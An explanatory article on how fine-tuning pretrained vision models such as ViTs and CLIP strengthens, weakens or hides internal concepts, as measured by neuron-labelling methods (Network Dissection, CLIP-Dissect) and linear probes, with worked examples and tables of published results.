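# How fine-tuning a vision model for one task strengthens some internal features and weakens others

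## Pretrained vision networks, fine-tuning and internal concepts

Fine-tuning means training a neural network further on a narrow task after it has learned from a broad collection of data. In computer vision, developers often build a specialised classifier by taking a network trained on millions of general photographs and training it further on a smaller set of images, such as birds or blood cells. This changes the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output), and with them the visual properties that its internal activity encodes. Some properties become easier to find inside the network, while others become harder to find or may disappear. A concept is a property that people can name, such as "striped", "beak" or "library". A feature is any pattern in the input that the network encodes internally, whether or not anybody has a word for it.

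### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function and outputs a new list of numbers, called its activations. Each position in that list is a neuron. A small component called the head converts the last layer's activations into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Everything before the head is called the image encoder.

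Convolutional networks (CNNs), such as the widely used ResNet-50, slide small filters across the image, so a neuron in an early layer depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which has much less of this built-in locality, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, or token. In every layer, a step called self-attention mixes information between all the tokens, however far apart their patches are, and a small two-layer network then processes each token separately. An extra token gathers a summary of the image for the head. The Base size has 12 layers, 768 numbers per token and 86 million weights. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found in *From Colors to Classes* that both CNNs and ViTs encode mostly colours and textures in early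 layers and more objects and organisms in late ones.

### The pretrained models

Research on fine-tuning repeatedly uses the same few pretrained models. All of them come in ViT versions, and they differ mainly in their training signal. The supervised ViT learned from human labels. Its common public version was trained on 14 million photographs from ImageNet-21k, sorted into about 21,000 classes.

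DINOv2 learned from 142 million unlabeled images by self-distillation, in which a "student" copy of the network learns to match the output that a "teacher" copy produces for a different view of the same image. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled this method up to a model with 7 billion weights and then compressed it into smaller models, including a ViT-Base. DINOv3's pretraining set held 1.689 billion curated images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of vision models on ultrasound scans.

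Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. For each batch of N = 32,768 pairs, training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairings and lowered that of the N² − N false ones. CLIP can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence such as "A photo of a violin." for each class, the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and CLIP predicts the class whose vector is closest to the image's vector. In effect, the text encoder generates the weights of a linear classifier. Zero-shot CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained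 on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs. It did poorly on satellite images, lymph-node tumours and counting objects, and gaps like these are a common reason to fine-tune.

### Training every weight, or only the head

To fine-tune a ViT, Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed the pretrained head and attached a new linear layer with one row of weights per class, all starting at zero. For 200 bird species and a ViT-Base, this layer has 768 × 200 = 153,600 weights, less than 0.2% as many as the encoder. If h is the encoder's summary of an image, the head computes the scores z = Wh + b, and a softmax function converts them into probabilities p that add up to one. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, −log p(correct class), which is about 0.1 when the network gives the right species a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01. Training moves the weights in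 small steps that reduce the average loss.

Full fine-tuning updates all the encoder's weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder's output h is Wᵀ(p − y), where W is the head's weight matrix, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Training therefore pushes h along directions that the head uses. Because W starts at zero, this gradient is zero at the first step, so only the head changes, and the encoder starts to change at the second step. Cross-entropy on bird photographs has no term for telling a violin from a cello, so the encoder keeps that distinction only to the extent that training leaves the relevant features undisturbed or that classifying birds requires them too.

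The alternative is to freeze the encoder and train only the new head. Every image then produces the same activations as before, so no concept inside the encoder can strengthen or weaken. Radford and colleagues evaluated pretrained models with linear classifiers of this sort because full fine-tuning adapts the encoder to each dataset and can hide what pretraining failed to learn. They accepted earlier evidence that fine-tuning gives higher accuracy on most image classification datasets, which is why people tolerate its side effects. However, Siméoni and colleagues reported better results with a frozen DINOv3 encoder than with specialised fine-tuned systems in object detection and image segmentation.

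A linear classifier on frozen activations is called a linear probe when it is used for measurement. Its accuracy indicates whether a weighted sum of the activations can extract a given piece of information.

### A concept as a neuron, a concept as a direction

The simplest place to look for a concept is a single neuron. Dorszewski and colleagues did this for the 768 output neurons of each ViT layer, assigning each a word on the basis of the images that activate it most. The other approach treats a concept as a direction in the space of all activations. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write a layer's activation for an image x as a weighted sum:

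a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + f₃(x)φ₃ + …

Here fᵢ(x) measures how strongly the i-th pattern is present in the image, and the feature vector φᵢ gives the direction and length with which the layer encodes it. Later layers recover fᵢ(x), with varying accuracy, by multiplying the activation by a readout vector. In the special case where a feature has a neuron to itself, φᵢ points along a single coordinate axis. The sum is a working assumption, and Masip and colleagues point out that some features, such as the days of the week in language models, seem to need more than one dimension.

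The choice between the two approaches matters because networks appear to encode more features than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a pigeonhole argument to show that some neurons must then respond to several features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, explains that the network can still keep the features nearly separate by giving them almost perpendicular directions.

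A layer of two neurons can encode three colour features, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation rises with red and falls with green or blue. The second's rises with green, falls with blue and does not respond to red, so neither neuron represents a single colour. If only green is present, a readout along the red direction returns −0.5, and a function that sets negative values to zero removes this error. If green and blue are both fully present, the green readout returns 0.5 instead of 1. This arrangement, called superposition, therefore causes little error when few features are active at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, identifies this sparsity as the condition for superposition to work.

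It is less certain how closely real networks resemble such examples. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an Anthropic study of superposition in small artificial models, notes that layers of real networks often contain both neurons with a single meaning and neurons with many, and that the share with many meanings grows with depth in InceptionV1, a CNN. The Anthropic team was much less sure that the exact geometry of its toy models would carry over to real networks.

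An experiment on an image generator gives some direct evidence that a concept should not be equated with the neurons identified for it. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026), the model could still draw dogs after all 14 neurons identified for "Dog" were switched off. Switching off the 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style but also damaged unrelated pictures. Some of the dog concept evidently lay outside the dog neurons, and the Van Gogh neurons probably encoded other things too. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge a corresponding limit in their own method. They analysed only the neurons with the more reliable labels, a little over 300 of the 768 in each layer, and do not claim to cover every concept that the models encode.

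### Four senses of gain and loss

A statement that fine-tuning "lost" or "gained" a concept can mean any of the following:

- Fewer neurons carry the concept's label than before, or more do.
- A linear probe reads the concept from the activations less accurately, or more accurately.
- An entry for the concept in a sparse dictionary stops firing, or starts. (The dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.)
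- The model's decisions depend on the concept less, or more.

Different measures of how fine-tuning affects a feature can disagree. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a DINOv3 model fine-tuned to recognise individual gorillas. The training loss pulled images of the same animal together and pushed different animals apart, without using the animals' sex. Probes for sex worked about equally well before and after fine-tuning, and in the fine-tuned model they scored 0.91 on animals absent from training, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the probe direction changed. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions was about 0.95 in the first layer and 0.25 in the last, and near the output a probe trained on one model worked less well on the other. Reusing the old last-layer probe would therefore make the feature seem weaker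 after fine-tuning, although a newly trained probe would not show this decline.

A probe can read a feature accurately even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model uses sex, Nolting and colleagues added the sex direction to the activations of a middle layer and looked at which other gorilla the model then judged most similar. The match switched to an animal of the opposite sex in 24% of cases, compared with less than 4% for random directions of the same strength. Age was almost as easy to probe, at 0.89, but pushing along the age direction had a substantial effect only at strengths that also drove many of the model's outputs out of their normal range. This doesn't settle whether the model uses age, because animals of the same age group formed tighter clusters, which are harder to push an image out of. The tests also cover only the fine-tuned model, so they don't show whether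 fine-tuning increased or decreased its use of these features.

Dictionary entries, like old probes, can overstate how much a network has lost. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained a small CNN on one group of image classes, built a dictionary for it, and then trained the network on further classes. Many entries stopped activating on the old images. A linear map from the new activations back to the old ones reactivated a large share of these entries, and the rest were all at least partly readable by a newly trained classifier. However, any score above zero counted as readable, and some entries had degraded badly.

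Suppose a pretrained ViT has a late-layer neuron labelled "violin", and after fine-tuning on 200 bird species, no neuron has that label. Each of the cases in the table's lower three rows would produce this result. The top row, in which only the head changes, is there for comparison.

| What fine-tuning did | "Violin" label | New probe for violins | Old dictionary entry | Role in bird decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
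| Trained a new head, encoder frozen | Stays | Unchanged | Fires as before | Probably slight |
| Turned the violin direction away from the neuron's axis | Goes | Can be unchanged | May fall silent | Probably slight |
| Shrank the violin vector to almost nothing | Goes | Falls, though cues such as polished wood may keep it above chance | Falls silent | None |
| Reused the violin direction for glossy brown plumage | Goes, as birds now activate the neuron most | Can be unchanged | Fires, on birds as well | Rises |

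The top row also involves a loss, because zero-shot CLIP can answer "violin" and a 200-species head cannot, even when their encoders are identical. In the bottom row, the "violin" label is missing too, but the model makes more use of the direction that once represented violins. Dorszewski and colleagues found fewer distinct labels in the late layers of ViTs fine-tuned on birds and on blood cells, and they describe some concepts as forgotten. Their label counts alone don't show whether a concept's vector shrank, changed direction or came to represent something else as well.

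## Counting concepts by labelling single neurons

Dorszewski and colleagues counted labels using a technique that grew out of work on convolutional networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built the first automatic procedure for naming every neuron in a vision network. The number of different names in a layer serves as a measure of its concept coverage, and repeating the labelling after fine-tuning shows which names have disappeared and which are new.

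### Network Dissection

A filter in a convolutional network produces a grid of activations for each image, called the activation map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Researchers call the filter a unit and treat it as one neuron. To name units, Bau and colleagues needed images in which people had marked where each concept appears, so they merged five labelled datasets into one collection, Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the annotations outline the concept pixel by pixel.

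The procedure for one unit has four steps:

1. Run all the Broden images through the network and find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and keep only the region above that level.
3. Compare this region with the region that annotators outlined for each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that lies in both regions divided by the area that lies in at least one, summed over the images.
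4. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

The number of different concepts with at least one detector is the layer's number of "unique detectors".

Suppose the images contain a million positions and horses cover 20,000 of them. The unit is strongly active at 5,000 positions, and 1,000 of these lie on horses. The union is then 24,000 positions and the IoU is 0.042, so the unit counts as a horse detector. A unit active at 5,000 random positions would hit horses at about 100 of them and score 0.004, so the cut-off is about ten times the chance level here. But four fifths of the horse detector's strong responses fall outside the horses.

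Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that the 0.04 cut-off is surprisingly low and that nobody has justified it. He adds that even the best example units overlap with their concepts by only about 30%. The 0.5% rule weakens this second objection because it limits the score a unit can reach. In the horse example, a unit that was strongly active only on horses would still score no more than 0.25. The first objection is fair, although Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors in every network without changing the networks' order. They also asked people to judge the automatic names. Among the units that people could interpret in AlexNet, an early CNN, raters accepted 71% of the names in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first.

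A more serious problem for studying fine-tuning is that the count can fall when the network has lost no information. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing each unit with a mixture of all the units. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. The next layer can undo a rotation exactly, so the rotated network can produce the same outputs as the original. Zhou, Bau and colleagues checked this in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) by retraining the upper layers of an AlexNet that classifies scenes. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the ordinary units and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. The number of unique detectors therefore measures how well concepts line up with single neurons, and fine-tuning can change that alignment without erasing a concept.

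### Fine-tuning AlexNet between objects and scenes

Zhou and colleagues also used Network Dissection to label the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer at intervals during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned one network from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of mostly single objects, to Places365, which has 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They fine-tuned another in the opposite direction.

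When a network trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on Places, its number of unique object detectors first fell and then kept rising. When a network trained on Places was fine-tuned on ImageNet, the number fell slowly. AlexNets trained from scratch on Places also have more unique detectors than those trained from scratch on ImageNet, probably because a scene contains many objects. So in each case, fine-tuning moved the count towards what training on the new task alone would have produced. Fine-tuning does not always lower the number of detectors, but neither of these target datasets is narrow.

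Slightly more than half of the 256 units kept their concept, 139 in the move to Places and 135 in the move to ImageNet. This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning had just rotated the whole layer. When a unit did change, the change could often be traced through training. One unit in the move to ImageNet switched from hair to dogs early in training. In the move to Places, a unit that had detected white dogs was labelled "white" and then "crystalline" before it became a waterfall detector. Two other dog units became detectors of horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures and corrals.

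Zhou and colleagues took the 117 units whose concepts changed during fine-tuning on Places and sorted them by what the old and new concepts had in common. They found a similar shape in 47 cases, a similar texture in 31, similar colours in 18 and a similar type of object in 13. Only 8 showed no clear resemblance.

These changes may be smaller than they appear from the labels. Network Dissection gives each unit only its best-scoring label, so a unit that responds to both white fur and white water can change label when the second response slightly overtakes the first. The labels also depend on the activation threshold. Zhou and colleagues describe two units that detect paintings and horses at the usual threshold but are both labelled "brown" at a looser one.

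### Naming neurons with CLIP

Network Dissection can use only concepts that somebody has outlined in a set of images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removes this restriction by using CLIP to measure how well a word fits an image. The method needs the network under study, a set of images to show it (the probe images) and a list of words. The images need no annotations, and the list can contain any words.

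The method first computes the concept-activation matrix P. Each entry Pᵢⱼ = Iᵢ · Tⱼ is the dot product of CLIP's vectors for image i and word j, and measures how well the word fits the image. The method then shows the same images to the network under study and records one number per neuron and image, such as the neuron's average activation over all positions. Finally, it labels each neuron with the word whose scores across the images best match the neuron's activations.

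Cosine similarity works poorly for this last comparison, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng instead use a score that depends mostly on the images that activate it strongly, which they call soft weighted pointwise mutual information, or soft WPMI:

score(t) = log ∏ₓ [1 + p(x ∈ B)(p(t | x) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

Here B is the set of images that strongly activate the neuron, and p(x ∈ B) is image x's membership in that set, from 0 to 1. P gives the probability p(t | x) that word t describes image x. An image with membership 1 multiplies the product by p(t | x), while an image with membership 0 multiplies it by 1. If three images have memberships of 1, 0.5 and 0, and "violin" fits them with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.01, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64. The final term, whose strength λ the user sets, lowers the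 relative score of words that fit almost any picture.

Each neuron in the last layer of a classifier has a known correct label, the name of its class. Oikarinen and Weng used these neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to test CLIP-Dissect. They used a language model to score how similar each label was to the class name, with identical phrases scoring 1. Using ImageNet's validation images and the 20,000 most common English words, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.53. Network Dissection, which needs annotated images, scored 0.30 with the images and concepts of Broden. CLIP-Dissect's score rose to 0.97 when the word list was replaced with the ImageNet class names, and fell to 0.37 when they kept the 20,000 words but took the probe images from CIFAR-100. The neurons were the same throughout, so these changes in CLIP-Dissect's score came entirely from the choice of words and images. Hidden neurons have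 no known correct label, but human judges found the description a good match for 65.5% of 500 random neurons on average.

### Vision transformers fine-tuned on birds and blood cells

Dorszewski and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on every layer of their ViTs, using 113,305 probe images from the ImageNet validation set and Broden, with the list of 20,000 common words as candidate labels. CLIP-Dissect labels every neuron, even when no word fits well, so they kept only the neurons that scored above the average for their layer. Across all the models, the remaining neurons had only 1,450 different labels. Under the researchers' supervision, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT sorted these labels into nine categories, such as "colors" and "objects and machines".

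The number of concepts in a layer is the number of different labels its neurons have, so ten neurons labelled "blue" count as one concept. A category's share is the percentage of labelled neurons that belong to it, so all ten of those neurons count towards the share of colours. In the pretrained ViTs, early layers had fewer than 100 concepts and late layers had about twice as many. The number of labelled neurons hardly changed between layers, but early layers had more duplicate labels. For example, 19 neurons in the first layer of the supervised ViT had the label "green".

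In the fine-tuning experiments, the supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP were trained on two datasets. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species. These resemble many of the pretraining images, but telling the species apart requires more attention to detail. BloodMNIST contains microscope images of eight kinds of blood cell, which are unlike the usual pretraining images. Each run lasted at most 10,000 steps, and the learning rate, which scales each weight update, was chosen using a validation set.

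| Model | Learning rate | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on blood cells | Shift in categories after training on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 0.0001 | 84% | 99% | Marginal |
| DINOv2 | 0.00001 | 87% | 99% | Almost none |
| CLIP | 0.00001 | 80% | 98% | Large rise in organisms and natural elements in late layers |

With both datasets, the number of distinct labels in late layers fell when averaged over the three models. The mix of categories also changed. After training on blood cells, colours and textures made up a larger share of the labelled neurons, and organisms, objects and activities a smaller one. This is roughly what one would expect, since colour and shape are the main clues to a cell's type. After training on birds, the share of colours rose, textures stayed about the same, and objects, places and activities fell. The researchers were surprised that the category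 for natural elements and organisms, which would include any bird concept, grew only slightly.

Most of that small growth came from CLIP. Dorszewski and colleagues think the supervised ViT and DINOv2 changed less because they could already tell animals apart well. The neuron labels from before fine-tuning fit this explanation. In the late layers, the supervised ViT and DINOv2 already had very high shares of neurons labelled as organisms and natural elements, whereas about a quarter of CLIP's labelled neurons were for activities such as golf or cooking. Learning rates don't explain the difference, because CLIP and DINOv2 used the same one and the supervised ViT changed little with a rate ten times as high.

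DINOv2 also had the best accuracy on birds, so a model can learn a fine-grained task well with hardly any visible change in its labels. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* reports something similar for a lighter form of adaptation that uses learned prompts, where concepts already present in the original model explain most of the gains. Still, three models are too few to establish a link between pretraining and the amount of change. DINOv2's labels did shift strongly towards colours and textures when it learned to classify blood cells, so it does not resist change in general.

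Dorszewski and colleagues suspect that the models trained on blood cells lost more of their ability to generalise. They did not test the fine-tuned models on other tasks, so their suspicion depends on how much one can infer from the neuron labels.

### Why a category's share can rise when nothing in it has changed

Shares add up to 100%, so if one falls, others have to rise. Suppose a late layer has 320 labelled neurons before fine-tuning: 128 for organisms (40%), 96 for objects (30%), 16 for colours (5%) and 80 for everything else. Fine-tuning then disrupts 60 of the object neurons so badly that no word fits them, and leaves every other neuron unchanged. With a fixed cut-off, 260 labelled neurons remain. The share for organisms rises from 40% to 49% and the share for colours from 5% to 6%, even though no neuron has started responding to organisms or colours.

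Using the layer's average score as the cut-off can make this worse. The 60 disrupted neurons now have low scores, which lower the average, so some neurons that were just below the old cut-off now pass. If 60 of them pass, the total is back to 320. If 20 of those have colour labels, the number of colour neurons appears to jump from 16 to 36, and their share from 5% to 11%, again without any change in the colour neurons themselves. An average cut-off tends to keep a similar number of neurons whatever happens to the quality of their labels. In the pretrained ViTs, it kept between 309 and 331 per layer on average. If fine-tuning made every label in a layer fit worse by the same amount, the cut-off would drop by that amount and the same neurons would pass.

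This doubt applies to CLIP's large shift on birds. For example, organisms might make up 30% of a layer's labelled neurons and activities 25%. If most of the activity neurons then lost their labels, so that activities fell to 5%, the share of organisms would rise to 38% without any new organism neurons.

Dorszewski and colleagues used the average score as their cut-off because scores vary with the probe images and the word list. They report that a fixed cut-off leaves their results on categories and fine-tuning unchanged, which is a good answer to the problem of the moving cut-off. The first problem remains, because even with a fixed cut-off, one category's share can rise simply because other categories lose neurons. Comparing the number of neurons in each category, at the same fixed cut-off before and after fine-tuning, would distinguish a real gain in colour neurons from a loss in other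 categories.

### Missing words and unfamiliar images

Counting the different concepts avoids the problem that one concept's share can grow only if others shrink, but the count depends on the vocabulary. Telling 200 bird species apart requires recognising details such as a pale ring around the eye, a barred flank or a forked tail, and a list of common single words has no entry for most of these. If fine-tuning produced 20 neurons for 20 such details and CLIP-Dissect labelled them all "bird", the network would have gained 20 features, but they would count as one concept. If those neurons had previously had 20 different labels, the count would fall by about 19.

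Tests on output neurons show that this is a practical problem. Those neurons represented ImageNet classes, and switching the candidate labels from the class names to the 20,000 common words reduced the similarity score from 0.97 to 0.53. Oikarinen and Weng also note that their method sometimes gives neurons labels that are too general. The surprisingly small growth in organism concepts after training on birds therefore has two possible explanations. Either the models already had the features they needed, as Dorszewski and colleagues believe, or they developed new ones that the word list had no terms for. Repeating the analysis with terms for plumage and anatomy would help decide between these explanations.

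Sorting the words into categories also introduces errors. For example, "Merlin" is categorised as a name, though a merlin is also a small falcon, and the researchers left names out of their detailed analysis. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are subjective. They say they are confident that a different categorisation or word list would not change their main conclusions, but they do not report trying one.

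The probe images create a similar difficulty, especially for the models trained on blood cells. ImageNet and Broden contain everyday objects, scenes and textures. A neuron that responds to the lobed nucleus of a white blood cell will get its label from whichever of these pictures activate it, perhaps purple flowers or a mottled fabric, and may be labelled "purple". This could explain some of the shift towards colours and textures. The drop from 0.53 to 0.37 when Oikarinen and Weng changed the probe images indicates roughly how much unsuitable pictures can worsen the labels. They report that CLIP-Dissect can identify concepts that are absent from the probe images, but this only works if other images activate the neuron in a revealing way. Adding blood-cell images might not be enough, as CLIP would still have to name what they show.

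Labelling single neurons is better at finding losses than gains. The method uses general images and common words, which suit the concepts a pretrained model starts with, such as "library" or "violin", but are a poor match for whatever a specialised task adds. Using the same images and words before and after fine-tuning makes the comparison fair for the original concepts. A fall in the number of labels is therefore reasonable evidence that fewer neurons respond cleanly to familiar concepts, but weak evidence that the network as a whole encodes less.

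### Whether the network uses what its neurons detect

Most neuron labels are chosen by searching for what activates a neuron. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) argues that one also has to check how the neuron responds to everything else. After fine-tuning on birds, a neuron might gain a strong response to glossy brown feathers but keep the label "violin" because it still responds slightly more strongly to violins, so the labels would miss the gain.

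Freiesleben also argues that a neuron represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or altering it changes how the concept affects the network's predictions. Labelling a neuron addresses the first condition at most. He points out that concepts are often spread over many units, with up to 37 units in one ResNet matching "airplane". He considers the early evidence from removing units weak because removal reduced accuracy on the affected class by only about 8% on average.

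Later experiments found much larger effects. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They removed units from its last convolutional layer by setting their output to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others, where guessing would give 50%. For ski resorts, removing the 4 most important of the layer's 512 units, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, while keeping only those 20 left it at 77.7%. Results for the other scenes were similar. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered accuracy to 53.0%.

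At least some labelled units therefore play the role their names suggest. The units that mattered to many kinds of scene also tended to match their concepts more closely. Removing the 20 ski-resort units lowered the network's accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene only from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the loss of a specific ability can easily go unnoticed.

But the researchers chose these units for their effect on a scene and looked up their labels afterwards, which doesn't establish that a unit chosen for its label will have an effect. The closest evidence for that in the same work comes from a network that generates pictures of churches. When the researchers removed the 20 units that best matched "tree", the area covered by trees shrank by 53.3%. The labels had picked out units that the network used to draw trees, though nearly half of the tree area remained.

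Neither network had been fine-tuned for a narrower task, and neither was a vision transformer. Dorszewski and colleagues respond to doubts about labelling single neurons by arguing that their cut-off excludes neurons without a clear meaning, so the models have really learned the reported concepts. This argument supports the claim that a well-labelled neuron responds to its concept. But testing whether the colour neurons in a fine-tuned bird classifier help it recognise birds would require switching them off and measuring its accuracy, and doing the same in the pretrained model with a newly trained head for comparison.

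## Testing with linear probes what the network can still tell apart

A linear probe combines all the neurons in a layer, so it can find a concept that no longer lines up with a single neuron. A random rotation like the one in the AlexNet experiment does not change the best accuracy a probe can reach, since the probe can learn rotated weights. To compare a network before and after fine-tuning, researchers train one probe on each version's activations for the same labelled dataset and see which probe classifies new images better.

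### Why zero-shot accuracy misleads after fine-tuning

If a CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy falls after fine-tuning, that does not necessarily mean its image encoder has become worse at telling the classes apart. Zero-shot classification needs no training, but it labels a picture of a violin correctly only if the image's vector lies closer to the text vector for "violin" than to the one for "cello" or any other class. Fine-tuning for classification usually changes the image encoder and leaves the text encoder alone. The image vectors can then drift away from the text vectors while the classes remain just as easy to tell apart.

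Suppose the text vectors are (1, 0) for "violin" and (0, 1) for "cello", and the pretrained encoder places violin photographs near (0.9, 0.3) and cello photographs near (0.3, 0.9). Each photograph has a larger dot product with the correct word's vector, so CLIP labels them all correctly. Fine-tuning on birds then rotates the photograph vectors by 90 degrees, to (−0.3, 0.9) for violins and (−0.9, 0.3) for cellos. CLIP now labels every photograph "cello". With equal numbers of each instrument, zero-shot accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, which is chance. The two groups are still as far apart as before, though, and a new probe that uses (0, 1) for violins and (−1, 0) for cellos classifies every photograph correctly.

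Zero-shot accuracy can fall even when the image encoder hasn't changed. CoOp, a method for adapting CLIP, keeps the image and text encoders frozen and learns only the vectors that replace the words around the class name in the prompt. Huang, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Proxy-FDA*, trained CoOp on some of the classes in each of 11 datasets and tested it on the remaining classes, where accuracy was on average 11 points lower than with the original CLIP. A linear probe on the image encoder would show no loss, because the encoder still gives each image the same vector as before.

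### A measure of concept forgetting

For these reasons, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, based their measure on probes:

Δ(D) = A(fine-tuned encoder, D) − A(pretrained encoder, D)

D is a labelled dataset other than the one used for fine-tuning, and A is the test accuracy of a linear probe trained on the frozen encoder's output for D's training images. Each encoder gets a newly trained probe, so a change of direction like the one in the violin example doesn't lower A. Δ is negative when the classes in D have become harder to separate, which Mukhoti and colleagues call concept forgetting, and positive when they have become easier to separate, which the paper calls positive forward transfer. When Δ is zero, gains on some classes may still be cancelling out losses on others.

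CIFAR-100, for example, contains small photographs of 100 classes of animals, plants, vehicles and other things. A probe on the pretrained CLIP encoder classified 79.62% of its test images correctly. After ordinary fine-tuning of the encoder on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images showing ten types of landscape, a new probe classified 69.85% correctly. The change in accuracy is therefore Δ = 69.85 − 79.62 = −9.77 points, or 977 more errors on the 10,000 test images.

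The older term "catastrophic forgetting" describes a network that does worse on its first task after learning a second. Mukhoti and colleagues concede that their "concept forgetting" is very similar, but they use a separate name because CLIP can't be retested on its first task in the same way. People who fine-tune CLIP often don't have the image-text pairs it was trained on, and nobody has a list of what it learned from them. Testing on a dataset D samples only a small part of that knowledge.

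### Six ways of fine-tuning CLIP on ten datasets

Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32, a Base-size encoder that splits images into 32 × 32-pixel patches. They fine-tuned it separately on each of ten datasets with each of six existing methods. The datasets cover car models, small photographs of everyday things (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), textures (DTD), satellite images (EuroSAT), German traffic signs (GTSRB), handwritten digits (MNIST), aerial scenes (RESISC45), house numbers (SVHN) and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

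| Method | How it trains | Mean accuracy on the new task | Mean probe change on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZS-init-CE | Cross-entropy; the head starts from CLIP's text vectors | 91.9% | −4.4 points |
| LP-init-CE | The same, but the head starts as a trained linear probe | 91.6% | −2.6 points |
| FLYP | CLIP's original contrastive loss, updating both encoders | 92.2% | −5.1 points |
| FLYP-CE | Cross-entropy, updating both encoders | 91.7% | −3.9 points |
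| ZS-init-L2SP | ZS-init-CE with a penalty for moving the encoder's weights | 90.8% | −1.6 points |
| LP-init-L2SP | LP-init-CE with the same penalty | 90.7% | +0.3 points |

ZS-init-CE, the ordinary way to fine-tune CLIP, loses 4.4 points on average, but the results for individual datasets vary widely. After fine-tuning on EuroSAT, probe accuracy on EuroSAT rose by 2.7 to 3.3 points under all six methods, and accuracy on nearly every other dataset fell. The next table gives the changes in points for two of the methods.

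| Tested on | Probe accuracy before | Probe change, ZS-init-CE | Zero-shot change, ZS-init-CE | Probe change, LP-init-L2SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 95.6% | +3.2 | +52.4 | +2.7 |
| Car models | 80.8% | −7.9 | −12.3 | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | −5.3 | −18.0 | −0.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.6% | −9.8 | −24.6 | −0.6 |
| DTD | 72.1% | −5.9 | −7.1 | +0.05 |
| GTSRB | 86.7% | −8.4 | −6.4 | −1.2 |
| MNIST | 98.7% | −1.3 | −7.8 | −0.2 |
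| RESISC45 | 91.9% | −2.2 | −28.4 | +0.05 |
| SVHN | 65.5% | −5.1 | −14.2 | −2.5 |

On RESISC45, zero-shot accuracy fell by 28 points and probe accuracy by only 2. Most of the apparent damage to aerial scenes was therefore a mismatch between images and text. Updating the text encoder as well doesn't prevent this mismatch. Under FLYP, which updates both encoders, zero-shot accuracy on RESISC45 fell by 41 points and probe accuracy by 4. On traffic signs, however, probe accuracy fell further than zero-shot accuracy, so no fixed correction would convert one measure into the other.

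Zero-shot accuracy can also exaggerate gains in what the network can tell apart. Before fine-tuning, a probe on the encoder already classified 95.6% of EuroSAT's images correctly, so most of the 52-point zero-shot improvement came from aligning image vectors with the class names. Fine-tuning on house numbers raised zero-shot accuracy on handwritten digits by 38 points, while probe accuracy stayed at about 98.6%. On traffic signs, the same run lowered zero-shot accuracy by 8.3 points but raised probe accuracy by 1.8 points.

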